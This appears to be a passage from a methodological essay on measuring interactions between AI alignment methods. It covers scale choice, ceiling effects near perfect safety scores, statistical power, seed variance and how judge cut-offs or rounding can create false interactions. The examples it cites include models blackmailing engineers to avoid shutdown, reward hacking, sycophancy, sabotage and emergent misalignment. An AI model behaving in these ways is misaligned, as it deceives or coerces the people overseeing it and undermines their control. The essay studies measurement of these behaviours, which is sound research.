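Educational researchers apply a related check to the tests themselves. The Rasch model, a standard model of test scores, assumes that the log-odds of a correct answer equal a person's ability minus the question's difficulty, so the effects of person and question add. In *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, Student and Read (2025) studied a method that draws thousands of random three-by-three tables from the results and estimates how often they violate the cancellation conditions. They compared this rate with the rate in simulated data that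 obey the Rasch model. The method was too weak to detect their simulated violations reliably with 250 respondents, but it worked quite consistently with 1,000. On a safety test the respondents would be AI models, and even the HarmBench analysis by Stewart and colleagues had only 81.

### Matching amounts of training data

Another approach compares amounts of training instead of scores. Pharmacologists similarly call one drug twice as potent as another when half the dose has the same effect. Suppose developers train models on different amounts of text about well-behaved AIs and get these invented misalignment rates.

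| Tokens of added documents | 100 million | 200 million | 400 million | 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 40% | 30% | 18% | 9% |
| Filtered | 30% | 18% | 9% | 4% |

Filtering lowers the rate by 10, 12, 9 and 5 points, so there is an interaction in percentage points. There is also an interaction in log-odds, but in the other direction, because the effect of filtering grows from −0.44 to −0.86. Yet wherever the two rows can be compared, filtering is equivalent to doubling the documents. For example, the filtered model with 100 million tokens matches the unfiltered model with 200 million, and the filtered model with 200 million matches the unfiltered one with 400 million.

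If that holds for every amount, the two factors are additive on some scale. Suppose an unfiltered model has rate g(n) after n tokens and a filtered one has rate g(kn), for some constant k, here 2. One such scale replaces each rate with the logarithm of the number of tokens an unfiltered model would need to reach it. An unfiltered model then scores log n and a filtered one scores log n + log k, so filtering adds log k whatever the value of n.

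The comparison uses only the points at which two models have equal scores, so changing the outcome scale doesn't affect it. Two models that both score 30%, for example, also both score −0.85 in log-odds. But the comparison does depend on how we measure the dose. A method equivalent to a fixed extra 100 million tokens would be additive in tokens but not in log tokens. A multiplier that changes with the amount of data is therefore an interaction on the log-token scale, but another dose scale might remove it.

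Dose equivalence can fail in several ways:

- The curve may not be monotonic. If more documents sometimes make a model worse, one score can match several doses.
- Some scores may be out of reach. If documents alone never bring the rate below 5%, no dose matches a filtered model at 3%.
- Matches become imprecise where the curve is flat, since a small error in the rate then corresponds to a large difference in tokens.
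- A multiplier has no effect on a dose of zero. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering lowered misalignment even without any added documents, so it can't simply have multiplied them. Ordinary web text might count as a small dose, but nobody knows how large.

The amount of data may also be a poor measure of the dose. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, training on about 500 million tokens of aligned documents after midtraining gave a misalignment rate of 0.9%, while spreading about 5.5 billion tokens over all of pretraining and midtraining gave 9.2%. After post-training, the rates were similar, at 15.2% and 13.2%. Any rule for equating amounts of data would have to account for when the data is used and what training follows.

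### A sign change after post-training

The most promising crossover in that experiment involves post-training. Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations, then direct preference optimisation. They also trained models on documents in which AIs take the misaligned option. The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions. Its last four columns give the rates after post-training, first with no system prompt and then with prompts that call the model "an AI assistant", "a helpful AI assistant" and "a helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant" (HHH).

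| Model | Before | No prompt | AI | Helpful | HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 32.5% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 46.8% | 46.3% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned documents after midtraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 47.1% | 42.6% |
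| Aligned documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 14.1% | 9.3% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 20.2% | 22.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned documents after midtraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | 14.4% | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| Filtered, aligned documents throughout | 4.2% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 10.8% | 7.3% |
| Filtered, aligned documents in midtraining | 2.3% | 20.4% | 17.5% | 18.2% | 12.6% |
| Filtered, aligned documents after midtraining | 2.8% | 11.9% | 14.5% | 15.1% | 12.4% |

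Without a system prompt, post-training lowered the unfiltered model's misalignment rate by 9.8 percentage points and raised the rate of the model with aligned documents throughout by 4.0 points. If both changes are real, this is a crossover interaction, and no change of scale removes it. The average effect of post-training on these two models is the smallest of the three effects, and it does depend on the scale. It is a reduction of 2.9 percentage points, but almost zero in log-odds, where the two changes are −0.41 and +0.41.

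The rise of 4.0 points has a rough standard error of 1.8, which again leaves out variation between training runs, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But the other five models with aligned documents also became more misaligned without a system prompt, by 9.1 to 18.2 points, and all six did so on the textbook questions, by 3.7 to 17.3 points. These are not six independent experiments, because some of the models share a pretraining checkpoint and all share a post-training recipe. Even so, chance differences between runs are unlikely to explain why all six became more misaligned.

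A more serious problem with the original pair is that the prompt changed along with the training. Before post-training, every question began by stating that the model was an artificial intelligence. The questions used after post-training omitted this, and one of their four wordings asked the model to choose the option that best matched its preferences. The "AI assistant" system prompt is probably the closest match to the original questions. With it, the unfiltered model's rate fell by only 3.7 points (rough standard error 2.6), and the rate of the model with aligned documents throughout rose by 3.2 points (standard error 1.5). With the HHH prompt, the latter model's rate barely changed (9.2% to 9.3%), which makes the pattern borderline at best.

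The interaction between post-training and the kind of midtraining documents, aligned or misaligned, is much more robust. Under all four prompts, post-training lowered the misaligned-document model's rate by at least 20 points and raised the aligned-document model's rate by at least 7.8 points, more than three times the rough standard error. The same happened on the textbook questions. This crossover is hard to attribute to the choice of prompt.

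Even a solid crossover supports a conclusion about the models' dispositions only if the same curve links disposition to score in every cell. Post-training could break this assumption by changing how models handle the question format. For example, if it made a model answer 10% of questions at random, a rate of 9.2% would become 13.3% with no change in disposition. Random answers could therefore explain the whole rise in the original pair, but they are a much less plausible explanation for the rise from 6.0% to 24.2%, because about 41% of answers would have to be random.

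Tice and colleagues attribute the rises to a mismatch in the training data. Their aligned documents deal with loss-of-control risks such as deception and power-seeking, whereas the safety examples in post-training mostly concern toxic language and misuse, such as requests for dangerous information. This could explain why post-training failed to reinforce what the documents had taught. But the mismatch alone doesn't explain why the same post-training made the models trained on misaligned documents so much better on the same questions. From the full set of rates, it looks more as if post-training partly overwrites earlier training and pulls most models towards a middling rate, perhaps 25% or 30%, so that models that start above that rate improve and models that start below it get worse. If so, the crossover is real but gives no reason to think that aligned documents make post-training harmful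 in general. Post-training data that covered loss-of-control risks might pull models towards a much lower rate, and the rises could then disappear.

The same table contains a second sign change. Adding misaligned documents throughout training raised the unfiltered model's rate from 44.7% to 50.8% before post-training, but after post-training without a system prompt, the model trained on these documents had the lower rate (26.9% against 34.9%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The evidence for this sign change is weaker than for the one with aligned documents. On the textbook questions, the two models had almost the same rate before post-training (39.6% and 40.1%), and misaligned documents added later in training raised the rate both before and after post-training. The crossover therefore depends on one model from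 one run. That model's misalignment had also dropped sharply early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on misaligned documents, and Tice and colleagues could not explain why.

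## What is hidden when safety scores are close to perfect?

Tice and colleagues could see post-training improve some models and worsen others because most of their misalignment rates were well above zero. On many safety tests, models now score closer to perfect. When almost every answer is safe, two ceiling effects (floor effects if the score counts failures) can hide differences between models. The first is compression, where a large change in disposition moves the score very little. The second is imprecision, where there are too few failures for researchers to tell how much the failure rate has changed. Running more prompts reduces the imprecision but not the compression.

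### Large changes that barely move the score

If the logistic curve links disposition to score, a method that lowers the log-odds of misalignment by 1 cuts a misalignment rate of 50% by 23 points, to 27%, but cuts a rate of 1% by only about 0.6 points, to 0.37%. The second cut removes almost two-thirds of the failures, but it would be invisible on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that a model can score near zero on a standard misalignment test and still misbehave often when the prompt changes. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. The usual test asks eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?"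 On these, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% and GPT-4.1's below 2.1%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. When the researchers added a system prompt asking for each answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the coding examples in the training data, GPT-4.1's rate rose to 31.2% with 20% insecure code and 43.3% with 90%.

Someone who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the share of insecure code hardly matters. But the compression of scores near the ceiling may not be the only reason the difference was hidden. The coding prompt may bring out a separate disposition that the model learned only for code-like contexts, which is the explanation Dubiński and colleagues lean towards. In that case, rescaling the standard score would not recover the difference.

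### Too few failures to count

Imprecision is easier to calculate. With n independent prompts, the variance of an observed rate is p(1 − p)/n. Converting the rate to log-odds multiplies small errors by the slope of the conversion, 1/(p(1 − p)), so it multiplies the variance by the square of that slope:

variance of the log-odds ≈ p(1 − p)/n × 1/(p(1 − p))² = 1/(np(1 − p)).

The variance of the estimated log-odds is approximately 1/(expected failures) + 1/(expected passes). When nearly every answer is safe, the second term is tiny, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A test with 10 failures in 10,000 prompts estimates the log-odds about as precisely as a test with 20 failures in 40 prompts.

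An interaction combines four log-odds. If all four rates are close to p, its variance is about 4/(np(1 − p)). Researchers often want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the interaction is real. At the usual 5% significance level, the interaction then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. For an interaction of 1 in log-odds, this gives

n ≈ 4 × 2.8² / (p(1 − p)) ≈ 31.4 / (p(1 − p)).

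| Misalignment rate | Rate after a fall of 1 in log-odds | Prompts needed per cell | Expected failures per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 125 | 63 |
| 10% | 3.9% | 350 | 35 |
| 1% | 0.37% | 3,200 | 32 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 31,400 | 31 |

At low failure rates, the experimenter needs a little over 30 failures in every cell, however many prompts that takes. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume equal rates in all four cells, which is impossible with an interaction of 1. If three cells have a rate of 1% and the fourth has a rate of 0.37%, the requirement rises from 3,200 prompts to about 4,500.

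An interaction of 1 is large, since it means that one method changes the odds of misalignment by a further factor of 2.7 when the other is present. The estimate for filtering and added documents on the article questions was −0.25. Detecting a true interaction of that size takes 16 times as many prompts as detecting an interaction of 1, or about 2,000 per cell at a rate of 50% and 51,000 at 1%.

Near-perfect scores can still look very precise in percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is 1.6 points at a failure rate of 50% and only 0.3 points at 1%. But effects shrink faster than standard errors. A small fixed change in log-odds is about 25 times smaller in percentage points at 1% than at 50%, while the standard error is only 5 times smaller.

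If a model passes every prompt, its estimated log-odds are infinite, so we can't calculate an interaction from them. We can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. A model that fails with probability p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A perfect score is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% on 100 prompts, or up to 0.3% on 1,000. Two models with perfect scores could easily differ tenfold in how often they fail.

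A common workaround adds half a failure and half a pass to each cell. A perfect score then has log-odds of failure of −6.9 with 500 prompts and −9.2 with 5,000, so any interaction calculated this way depends heavily on the number of prompts.

The calculations also assume that prompts are independent. Dubiński and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of the eight standard questions, which gives less information than 800 answers to different questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.05, the usual correction divides the 800 answers by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6, leaving the equivalent of about 134 independent answers. Some of this error cancels when every model answers the same questions, but the part that comes from questions affecting some models more than others remains.

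### Why more prompts cannot replace training runs

Extra prompts give a better measurement of one trained model, whereas a claim about a training method concerns the models that the method tends to produce. Suppose that models from the same recipe vary in log-odds with a standard deviation of σ, and that the experimenter trains r models per cell. The variance of the interaction is then about

(4/r) × (σ² + 1/(np(1 − p))).

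Adding prompts shrinks only the second term in the brackets. If σ = 0.5, about two-thirds of the runs of a typical 1% recipe would fall between 0.6% and 1.6%. With one run per cell, the interaction would then have a standard error of at least 1, even with unlimited prompts. Detecting an interaction of 1 with 80% power would take about eight runs per cell, or 32 models.

Error bars from a single run leave out variation between random seeds, which can change even the direction of an effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares the alignment of models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code, using two seeds. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the insecure version scored 0.33 points worse with one seed and 0.37 points better with the other. The second difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), so a researcher who had run only that seed could have reported that insecure code improves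 alignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was much larger and its direction was stable, but its size still varied from 3.06 to 4.42 points.

### When a benchmark counts as saturated

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the benchmark's ceiling, as inferred from the results so far. If the scores are indistinguishable but not approaching the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated. For example, the top models may all be stuck at 40%, and a better model could still score higher.

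They measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. A gap much smaller than its standard error gives an index close to 1. The index alone does not distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 showed saturation. Several datasets in the HELM Safety collection have also saturated.

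The index depends heavily on how test size enters the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of test items rather than the number itself, so that huge benchmarks do not automatically count as unsaturated. If the best model scores 99.5% and the fifth-best 98.5% on 10,000 items, the index is 0.60, which they would call moderate saturation. Using the full 10,000 in the standard error would make the index almost zero. The index is a reasonable warning sign, but an experimenter would do better to calculate the power to detect the interaction of interest.

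Saturation also depends on which models are tested. The questions from Tice and colleagues separated their small experimental models very well, but they would be of little use for comparing models as strong as GPT-5.2, which almost never chose the misaligned option when told to behave well.

### Inoculation prompting and alignment pretraining

The clearest example of a floor effect in research on combined methods involves inoculation prompting. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as changing the training prompts so that they explicitly request the unwanted behaviour. For instance, if the training examples contain code that cheats on its tests, the prompt includes an instruction to hard-code the solution. Developers leave that instruction out when they use the finished model, hoping it has learned to cheat only when asked.

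*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 conference paper, applied inoculation prompting to three models with 6.9 billion parameters each. Two had alignment pretraining, in which developers choose the pretraining data to encourage good behaviour, and the third was an unfiltered baseline. Without inoculation, the three models had emergent misalignment rates of 6.6% to 7.3%. With the strongest inoculation prompt, the rates fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%. The paper concludes that the two methods combine "without measurable interference".

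That conclusion rests on an equivalence test, in which the researcher assumes that two effects differ by more than a trivial amount and looks for evidence against that. In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes the effects are equal, so a small or noisy experiment can easily fail to find a difference. For the equivalence test, the researcher chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, here 3 percentage points, and runs two one-sided tests. One must reject a difference of −3 points or lower, and the other a difference of +3 points or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the researcher declares the effects equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3.

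The reported rates make this test fairly easy to pass. Inoculation lowered misalignment by 6.3 to 7.1 points in every model, so the effects differ by at most 0.8 points. The paper's confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 1 point for that difference. Even if the difference were 0.8 points, the 90% interval would run from about −1.0 to 2.6, which is inside the margin.

But once a method removes nearly all the failures, its effect in percentage points is almost equal to the starting rate. Models that start at about 7% and end near zero will have similar effects, even if their remaining failure rates differ by a large factor. The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the remaining rates all lie between 0.1% and 0.7%, so those rates could differ sevenfold. Here are two invented models at the ends of that range.

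| | Without inoculation | With inoculation | Fall in points | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 7.0% | 0.1% | 6.9 | 4.32 |
| Model B | 7.0% | 0.7% | 6.3 | 2.37 |

The interaction is 0.6 percentage points, well within the equivalence margin of 3 points. In log-odds it is 1.95, and model B fails seven times as often as model A. The equivalence result is correct for percentage points, but it provides almost no evidence about whether alignment pretraining changes how thoroughly inoculation works.

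Two models are unlikely to sit at opposite ends of their intervals, so a sevenfold difference is close to the outer limit. Comparing the models directly narrows the range only a little. Judging from the widths of the intervals, each model probably had about three to five failures. If two models each had four, the 95% interval for the ratio of their failure rates would run from about a quarter to four. Showing that the methods are equivalent to within a factor of two in the odds would take around 15,000 independent answers per model, assuming 80% power and no true interaction. The scorer would also have to be extremely accurate, because wrongly flagging one safe answer in 400 would alone produce a failure rate of 0.25%.

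The equivalence also held for two other prompt strengths. Those comparisons are more informative if the prompts left more misalignment, because an interaction would then have been easier to detect.

The starting rates of 6.6% to 7.3% also give little sign that alignment pretraining reduces emergent misalignment by itself. This fits a comment under the online post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs*, in which a member of a team made up mostly of the Tice group reports that alignment pretraining did not help against emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on risky advice. The experiment therefore shows that inoculation still works after alignment pretraining. Finding out whether the benefits of the two methods add up requires a test on which alignment pretraining has a benefit by itself.

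Prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt may lower safety scores enough to make an interaction easier to detect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 21% on questions similar to the training data. The rate rose to 51% when the system prompt contained the invented word that the model had learned to associate with bad behaviour. An experiment with rates in that range could detect an interaction of 1 in log-odds with a few hundred independent prompts per cell, although it would measure behaviour under those cues rather than in ordinary use.

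### OpenAI's test of alignment midtraining

Compression also makes studies harder to compare. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports testing Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs taking aligned actions, another trained on the same number of documents about AIs taking misaligned actions, and a third skipped this stage. All three were then trained to reason on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

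On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the aligned-document model best and the misaligned-document model worst. All three scored much higher than in the original study, and the gaps between them were smaller. OpenAI puts the original alignment scores at about 60% for models trained on misaligned documents and 75% for those trained on aligned ones.

A smaller gap at a higher score does not necessarily mean a weaker effect. Going from 60% to 75% doubles the odds of an aligned answer, from 1.5 to 3. If the misaligned-document model had scored 95%, the same doubling would have brought the other model only to 97.4%, shrinking the gap from 15 points to 2.4. To argue that the documents matter less for stronger models, someone needs to show that the gap shrank by more than this compression alone would cause.

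The same caution applies to OpenAI's finding that further reinforcement learning outweighs the effect of the documents. Scores on nearly all the chat tests improved during this training, and the percentage-point gap between any two scores has to shrink as both approach 100%.

Compression can't explain everything in the study. On a test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on misaligned documents behaved better than the one trained on aligned documents. On every chat test, both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. A ceiling can hide a benefit, but it doesn't reverse the order of the true rates. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment failures of either kind may make the subject more salient to a model. Because each condition was run only once, chance differences between runs are an equally plausible explanation for the reversal. The averages on the agentic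 tests, where models carry out tasks, did not differ significantly, which suggests that any benefit of these documents is hard to detect far from the situations they describe.

### Rates near zero at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced what it calls agentic misalignment. Tests for this behavior give a model a fictional job and a chance to do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various sets of examples and averaged its misalignment rate over three such tests.

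| Training data | Misalignment rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| No additional examples | 22% | −1.27 |
| Safe responses to similar scenarios | 15% | −1.73 |
| Safe responses that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% | −3.48 |
| A larger set of such responses | about 1% | −4.60 |

The first step removes 7 percentage points and the last removes only 2, but the last step is more than twice as large in log-odds (−1.12 compared with −0.47).

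Kutasov and colleagues also reached about 1% with a much smaller and quite different dataset, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The rate was 19% when they built this dataset without rewriting the model's responses, and 2%, which was within the error bars, when they built it without rewriting the users' prompts. The second result doesn't show that rewriting the prompts is unnecessary, because a rise from 1% to 2% doubles the failures. The same change in log-odds would take a model from 20% to 34%, which would be much easier to notice.

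The reported 19-fold reduction, from 19% to 1%, depends on a very small denominator. If the true final rate were 0.5%, the reduction would be 38-fold, and if it were 2%, 9.5-fold.

A model can also score near zero because it was trained on scenarios like those in the test. The first datasets in the table, which consisted of artificial situations very similar to the tests, lowered the measured rate but did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. In an experiment on interactions, if one cell had training on test-like scenarios and another did not, the curve linking disposition to score would differ between them. Neither adding prompts nor converting the scores to log-odds would then make them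 comparable.

According to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation. The test therefore can't rank those models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other failures in frontier models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a score of 0% reflects their current tests and doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

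Their paper also claims that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles, fine-tuning on high-quality conversations and using varied reinforcement learning "stack on top of each other", and that the first two interact positively with reinforcement learning. There is good evidence that the documents have an effect when the test leaves room for improvement, since a large set of them lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The claimed interaction is harder to assess, because starting reinforcement learning from a better model would produce a better final model even if the effects were only additive.

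### Did preference training protect models, or was there no room to move?

The same problem can occur at the opposite end of a scale, when a model already misbehaves almost every time. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to give similar outputs across related prompts or repeated attempts. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in particular ways, then applied consistency training and measured the change.

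One of these behaviours was sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. The test measured how often models accepted an incorrect answer to a simple arithmetic problem. Consistency training raised this rate by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In the Instruct version, which had already gone through preference training, the average change was −0.2 points. Africa and Mani conclude that preference training is "strongly protective against sycophancy" in this setting.

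We need to know each version's starting rate before accepting this. A model that already agrees with 98% of wrong answers can't become 20 points more sycophantic, however much its disposition changes. Africa and Mani give the starting rate as an average over all their models, 77.6%, with a standard deviation of 28.5 points. The base version rose by 19.8 points, so it must have started at 80.2% or lower on average. For the Instruct version, the average is consistent with both explanations. Some runs must have started very high, because rates with that average and standard deviation can't all be below about 88%.

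Preference training probably did protect the Instruct version if that version started at 50% and stayed there, but if it started near 100%, the result is almost no evidence either way. Starting rates for the two versions, ideally with the results of every run, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is graded, shows no sign of a similar interaction. Consistency training lowered it by 16.0 points in the base version and 14.9 in the Instruct version.

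Africa and Mani's main measure is the share of runs in which misalignment fell. It uses only the direction of each change, so it stays the same on any order-preserving scale, but floors and ceilings can still distort it. On StrongREJECT, which tests compliance with harmful requests (lower scores are safer), the models averaged 0.003 before consistency training, and scores rose afterwards in 489 of 494 runs. With so little room to fall, even random changes would have produced mostly rises. The increase in the average to 0.113 is much stronger evidence that consistency training made the models more willing to comply.

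## Can the way answers are scored and averaged create an interaction?

Two factors whose effects simply add can appear to interact in the reported scores, even when those scores are nowhere near a floor or ceiling. This can happen when a scorer reduces a degree of harm to a yes or no, when a scorer rounds it to a whole number, or when researchers average results over prompts that differ a lot in difficulty.

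### Where the scorer draws the line

Suppose every answer has a harm score, and each model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 2 with neither factor, and each factor lowers it by 1, so it is 0 with both. The scorer calls an answer unsafe if its harm score is above a cut-off. Here are the unsafe rates for four cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Neither factor | One factor | Both factors | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
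|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 50.0% | −20.5 | +0.42 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 2.3% | +20.5 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% | +11.5 | −0.75 |

The two factors seem to reinforce each other under a strict scorer (a cut-off of 0) but seem redundant, to exactly the same degree, under a more lenient one (a cut-off of 2), even though the models and their answers are the same in every row. More data wouldn't remove this disagreement, since with 1,000 independent answers per cell the 20.5-point interaction is already about nine times its standard error.

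In percentage points, a factor's effect is the share of answers it moves across the cut-off, and answers are densest around their average. With a cut-off of 0, the first factor moves the average from 2 to 1, still well above the cut-off, so only 13.6% of answers cross. The second factor moves the average from 1 to 0, and 34.1% cross. With a cut-off of 2, the first factor moves more answers across than the second.

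Log-odds give interactions with the opposite sign. Z-scores remove the interaction at every cut-off, but only because the example assumes normal noise. If the noise followed a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal, log-odds would remove it instead.

Real scorers can differ as much as the cut-offs in the table. Moving the cut-off from 0 to 3 changes the rate with neither factor from 98% to 16%, and the five scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran on one set of answers counted between 12% and 97% of them as unsafe. Those scorers probably differ in more than strictness. Still, two teams using the same models, prompts and scale could report interactions with opposite signs because they chose different scorers. A team that keeps the raw harm ratings can check for this by trying several cut-offs.

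Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether genes matter more in some environments than in others. Domingue, Trejo and colleagues (2020), in *Interactions between Polygenic Scores and Environments*, give the example of obesity, which researchers define by a cut-off on body mass index. If an environment raises everyone's index by the same amount, the effect of genes on the index stays the same. But if the increase puts more people close to the cut-off, genes will seem to have a larger effect on obesity. Domingue and colleagues add that the outcome with the cut-off is sometimes the one that matters, as when finishing college matters more than an extra year of schooling. The same could be true of whether an answer gives usable instructions for a weapon.

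### A cut-off can even produce a crossover

So far, every model's answers have varied in harm by the same amount. If a training factor also changes how much they vary, scoring with a cut-off can turn additive effects on harm into a crossover interaction. Suppose preference training lowers average harm by 0.25 and halves the spread, and the scorer labels any answer with harm above 0 as unsafe.

| | Average harm | Standard deviation | Unsafe answers |
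|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 1.00 | 1.0 | 84.1% |
| Filtering only | 0.00 | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| Preference training only | 0.75 | 0.5 | 93.3% |
| Both factors | −0.25 | 0.5 | 30.9% |

Preference training lowers average harm by the same amount with or without filtering, but it raises the unsafe rate by 9 points on unfiltered data and lowers it by 19 points on filtered data. Without filtering, the average answer's harm score is above the threshold for being counted as unsafe. Preference training also narrows the spread of scores around that average, so fewer answers fall below the threshold.

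Like any crossover, this one survives every order-preserving change of scale. But it describes only the share of answers harmful enough to count as unsafe, so it doesn't show that preference training makes the typical answer worse when the data are unfiltered. To check that, a researcher would need average harm or the whole distribution of harm scores, not just the unsafe rates.

### Why beating either method alone proves little

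A scorer that records more detail than "safe" or "unsafe" avoids a single cut-off, but researchers still need to know what scores to expect if the methods don't interact. Checking whether the combination does better or worse than each method alone is not enough, because two methods can do better together without interacting. In the invented experiment with rates of 70%, 60% and 50%, purely additive effects would have brought the fourth rate to 40%, which is better than either method achieved alone.

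*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines this mistake in audits of bias. It studies identity attributes mentioned in a prompt, such as gender or religion, rather than training factors, but the arithmetic is the same. Auditors often say a model shows intersectional bias if it treats people with two attributes worse than people with either one alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety than a reference group of Hindu men, and rates Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, Muslim women are rated 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. Their distance from the reference group is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is more than 3 or 4, so the usual criterion counts this as intersectional bias.

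More generally, write u and v for the shifts that two attributes cause, with u at least as long as v. If the effects add, the combination lies at u + v, and

|u + v|² − |u|² = |v|² + 2u·v.

This is positive unless the shifts point in strongly opposing directions. If the shifts are equal in length and the angle between them is less than 120°, additive effects meet the usual criterion.

The criterion can also miss a real interaction. If one factor lowers a harm score by 4 points and another raises it by 3, additive effects would give a net fall of 1. If the score instead fell by 3 with both factors, the interaction would be −2, but the combination would still do worse than the first factor alone.

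To find out how often the criterion misleads, Rahul and colleagues wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste. They had language models rate every person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. They then used three models' real answers to build 150 synthetic datasets in which each attribute kept its own effect but no two attributes interacted. Each dataset contained 738 subgroups, defined by pairs of attributes such as "rich" and "senior citizen".

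The usual criterion flagged an average of 66.1 subgroups per dataset, all of them falsely, and at least one in every dataset. Rahul and colleagues' method fits a model that adds the effects of all the attributes, then measures how far each subgroup is from the model's prediction. It flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset, with at least one false flag in 8.7% of datasets, against a target of 5%.

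Most of this difference comes from how the two approaches judge statistical significance. Auditors commonly shuffle the identity labels among the people to see what chance alone would produce. But shuffling removes each attribute's own effect as well as any interaction, so the test can detect any effect of identity, not just interactions. The additive method keeps each person's predicted score and randomly flips the sign of what is left over, which removes only the interactions. When Rahul and colleagues used sign-flipping with the usual criterion, its false flags almost vanished. It still found only 32% of the interactions that they planted in the data, whereas the additive method found 84%. These detection rates somewhat favor their method, because they planted a pattern that it had already found in real answers.

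An alignment researcher could easily make the same mistake by shuffling models among the four cells of an experiment. A significant result would then show only that training had some effect.

### Rounding to a rating scale

Those error rates are for continuous scores, but scorers usually give whole numbers. Rahul and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which the hidden score starts at 2.2 and two attributes each add 0.2. The starting score rounds to 2. Either attribute alone brings it to 2.4, which also rounds to 2, but both together bring it to 2.6, which rounds to 3. The answers are therefore 2, 2, 2 and 3, as if the attributes worked only in combination. In the same way, a judge model that rates safety on a five-point scale could make two additive training factors look like pure conjunctive dependence.

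Random variation between answers usually reduces the effect of rounding. If the hidden scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages of the rounded answers still show an interaction of about 0.53. With a standard deviation of 0.5, some answers round up and others down in every cell, and the interaction falls to about 0.002. Rounding is therefore the biggest problem when answers barely vary. Variation helps less near the ends of the scale, because the scorer can't go below the lowest rating or above the highest.

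When Rahul and colleagues rounded synthetic answers to the questionnaires' four-point and five-point scales, the additive method gave false positives in 20% of datasets. Published alternatives did so in at least 73%. The alternative with the 73% rate was one of two that took so long to run that the researchers tried them on only 30 datasets.

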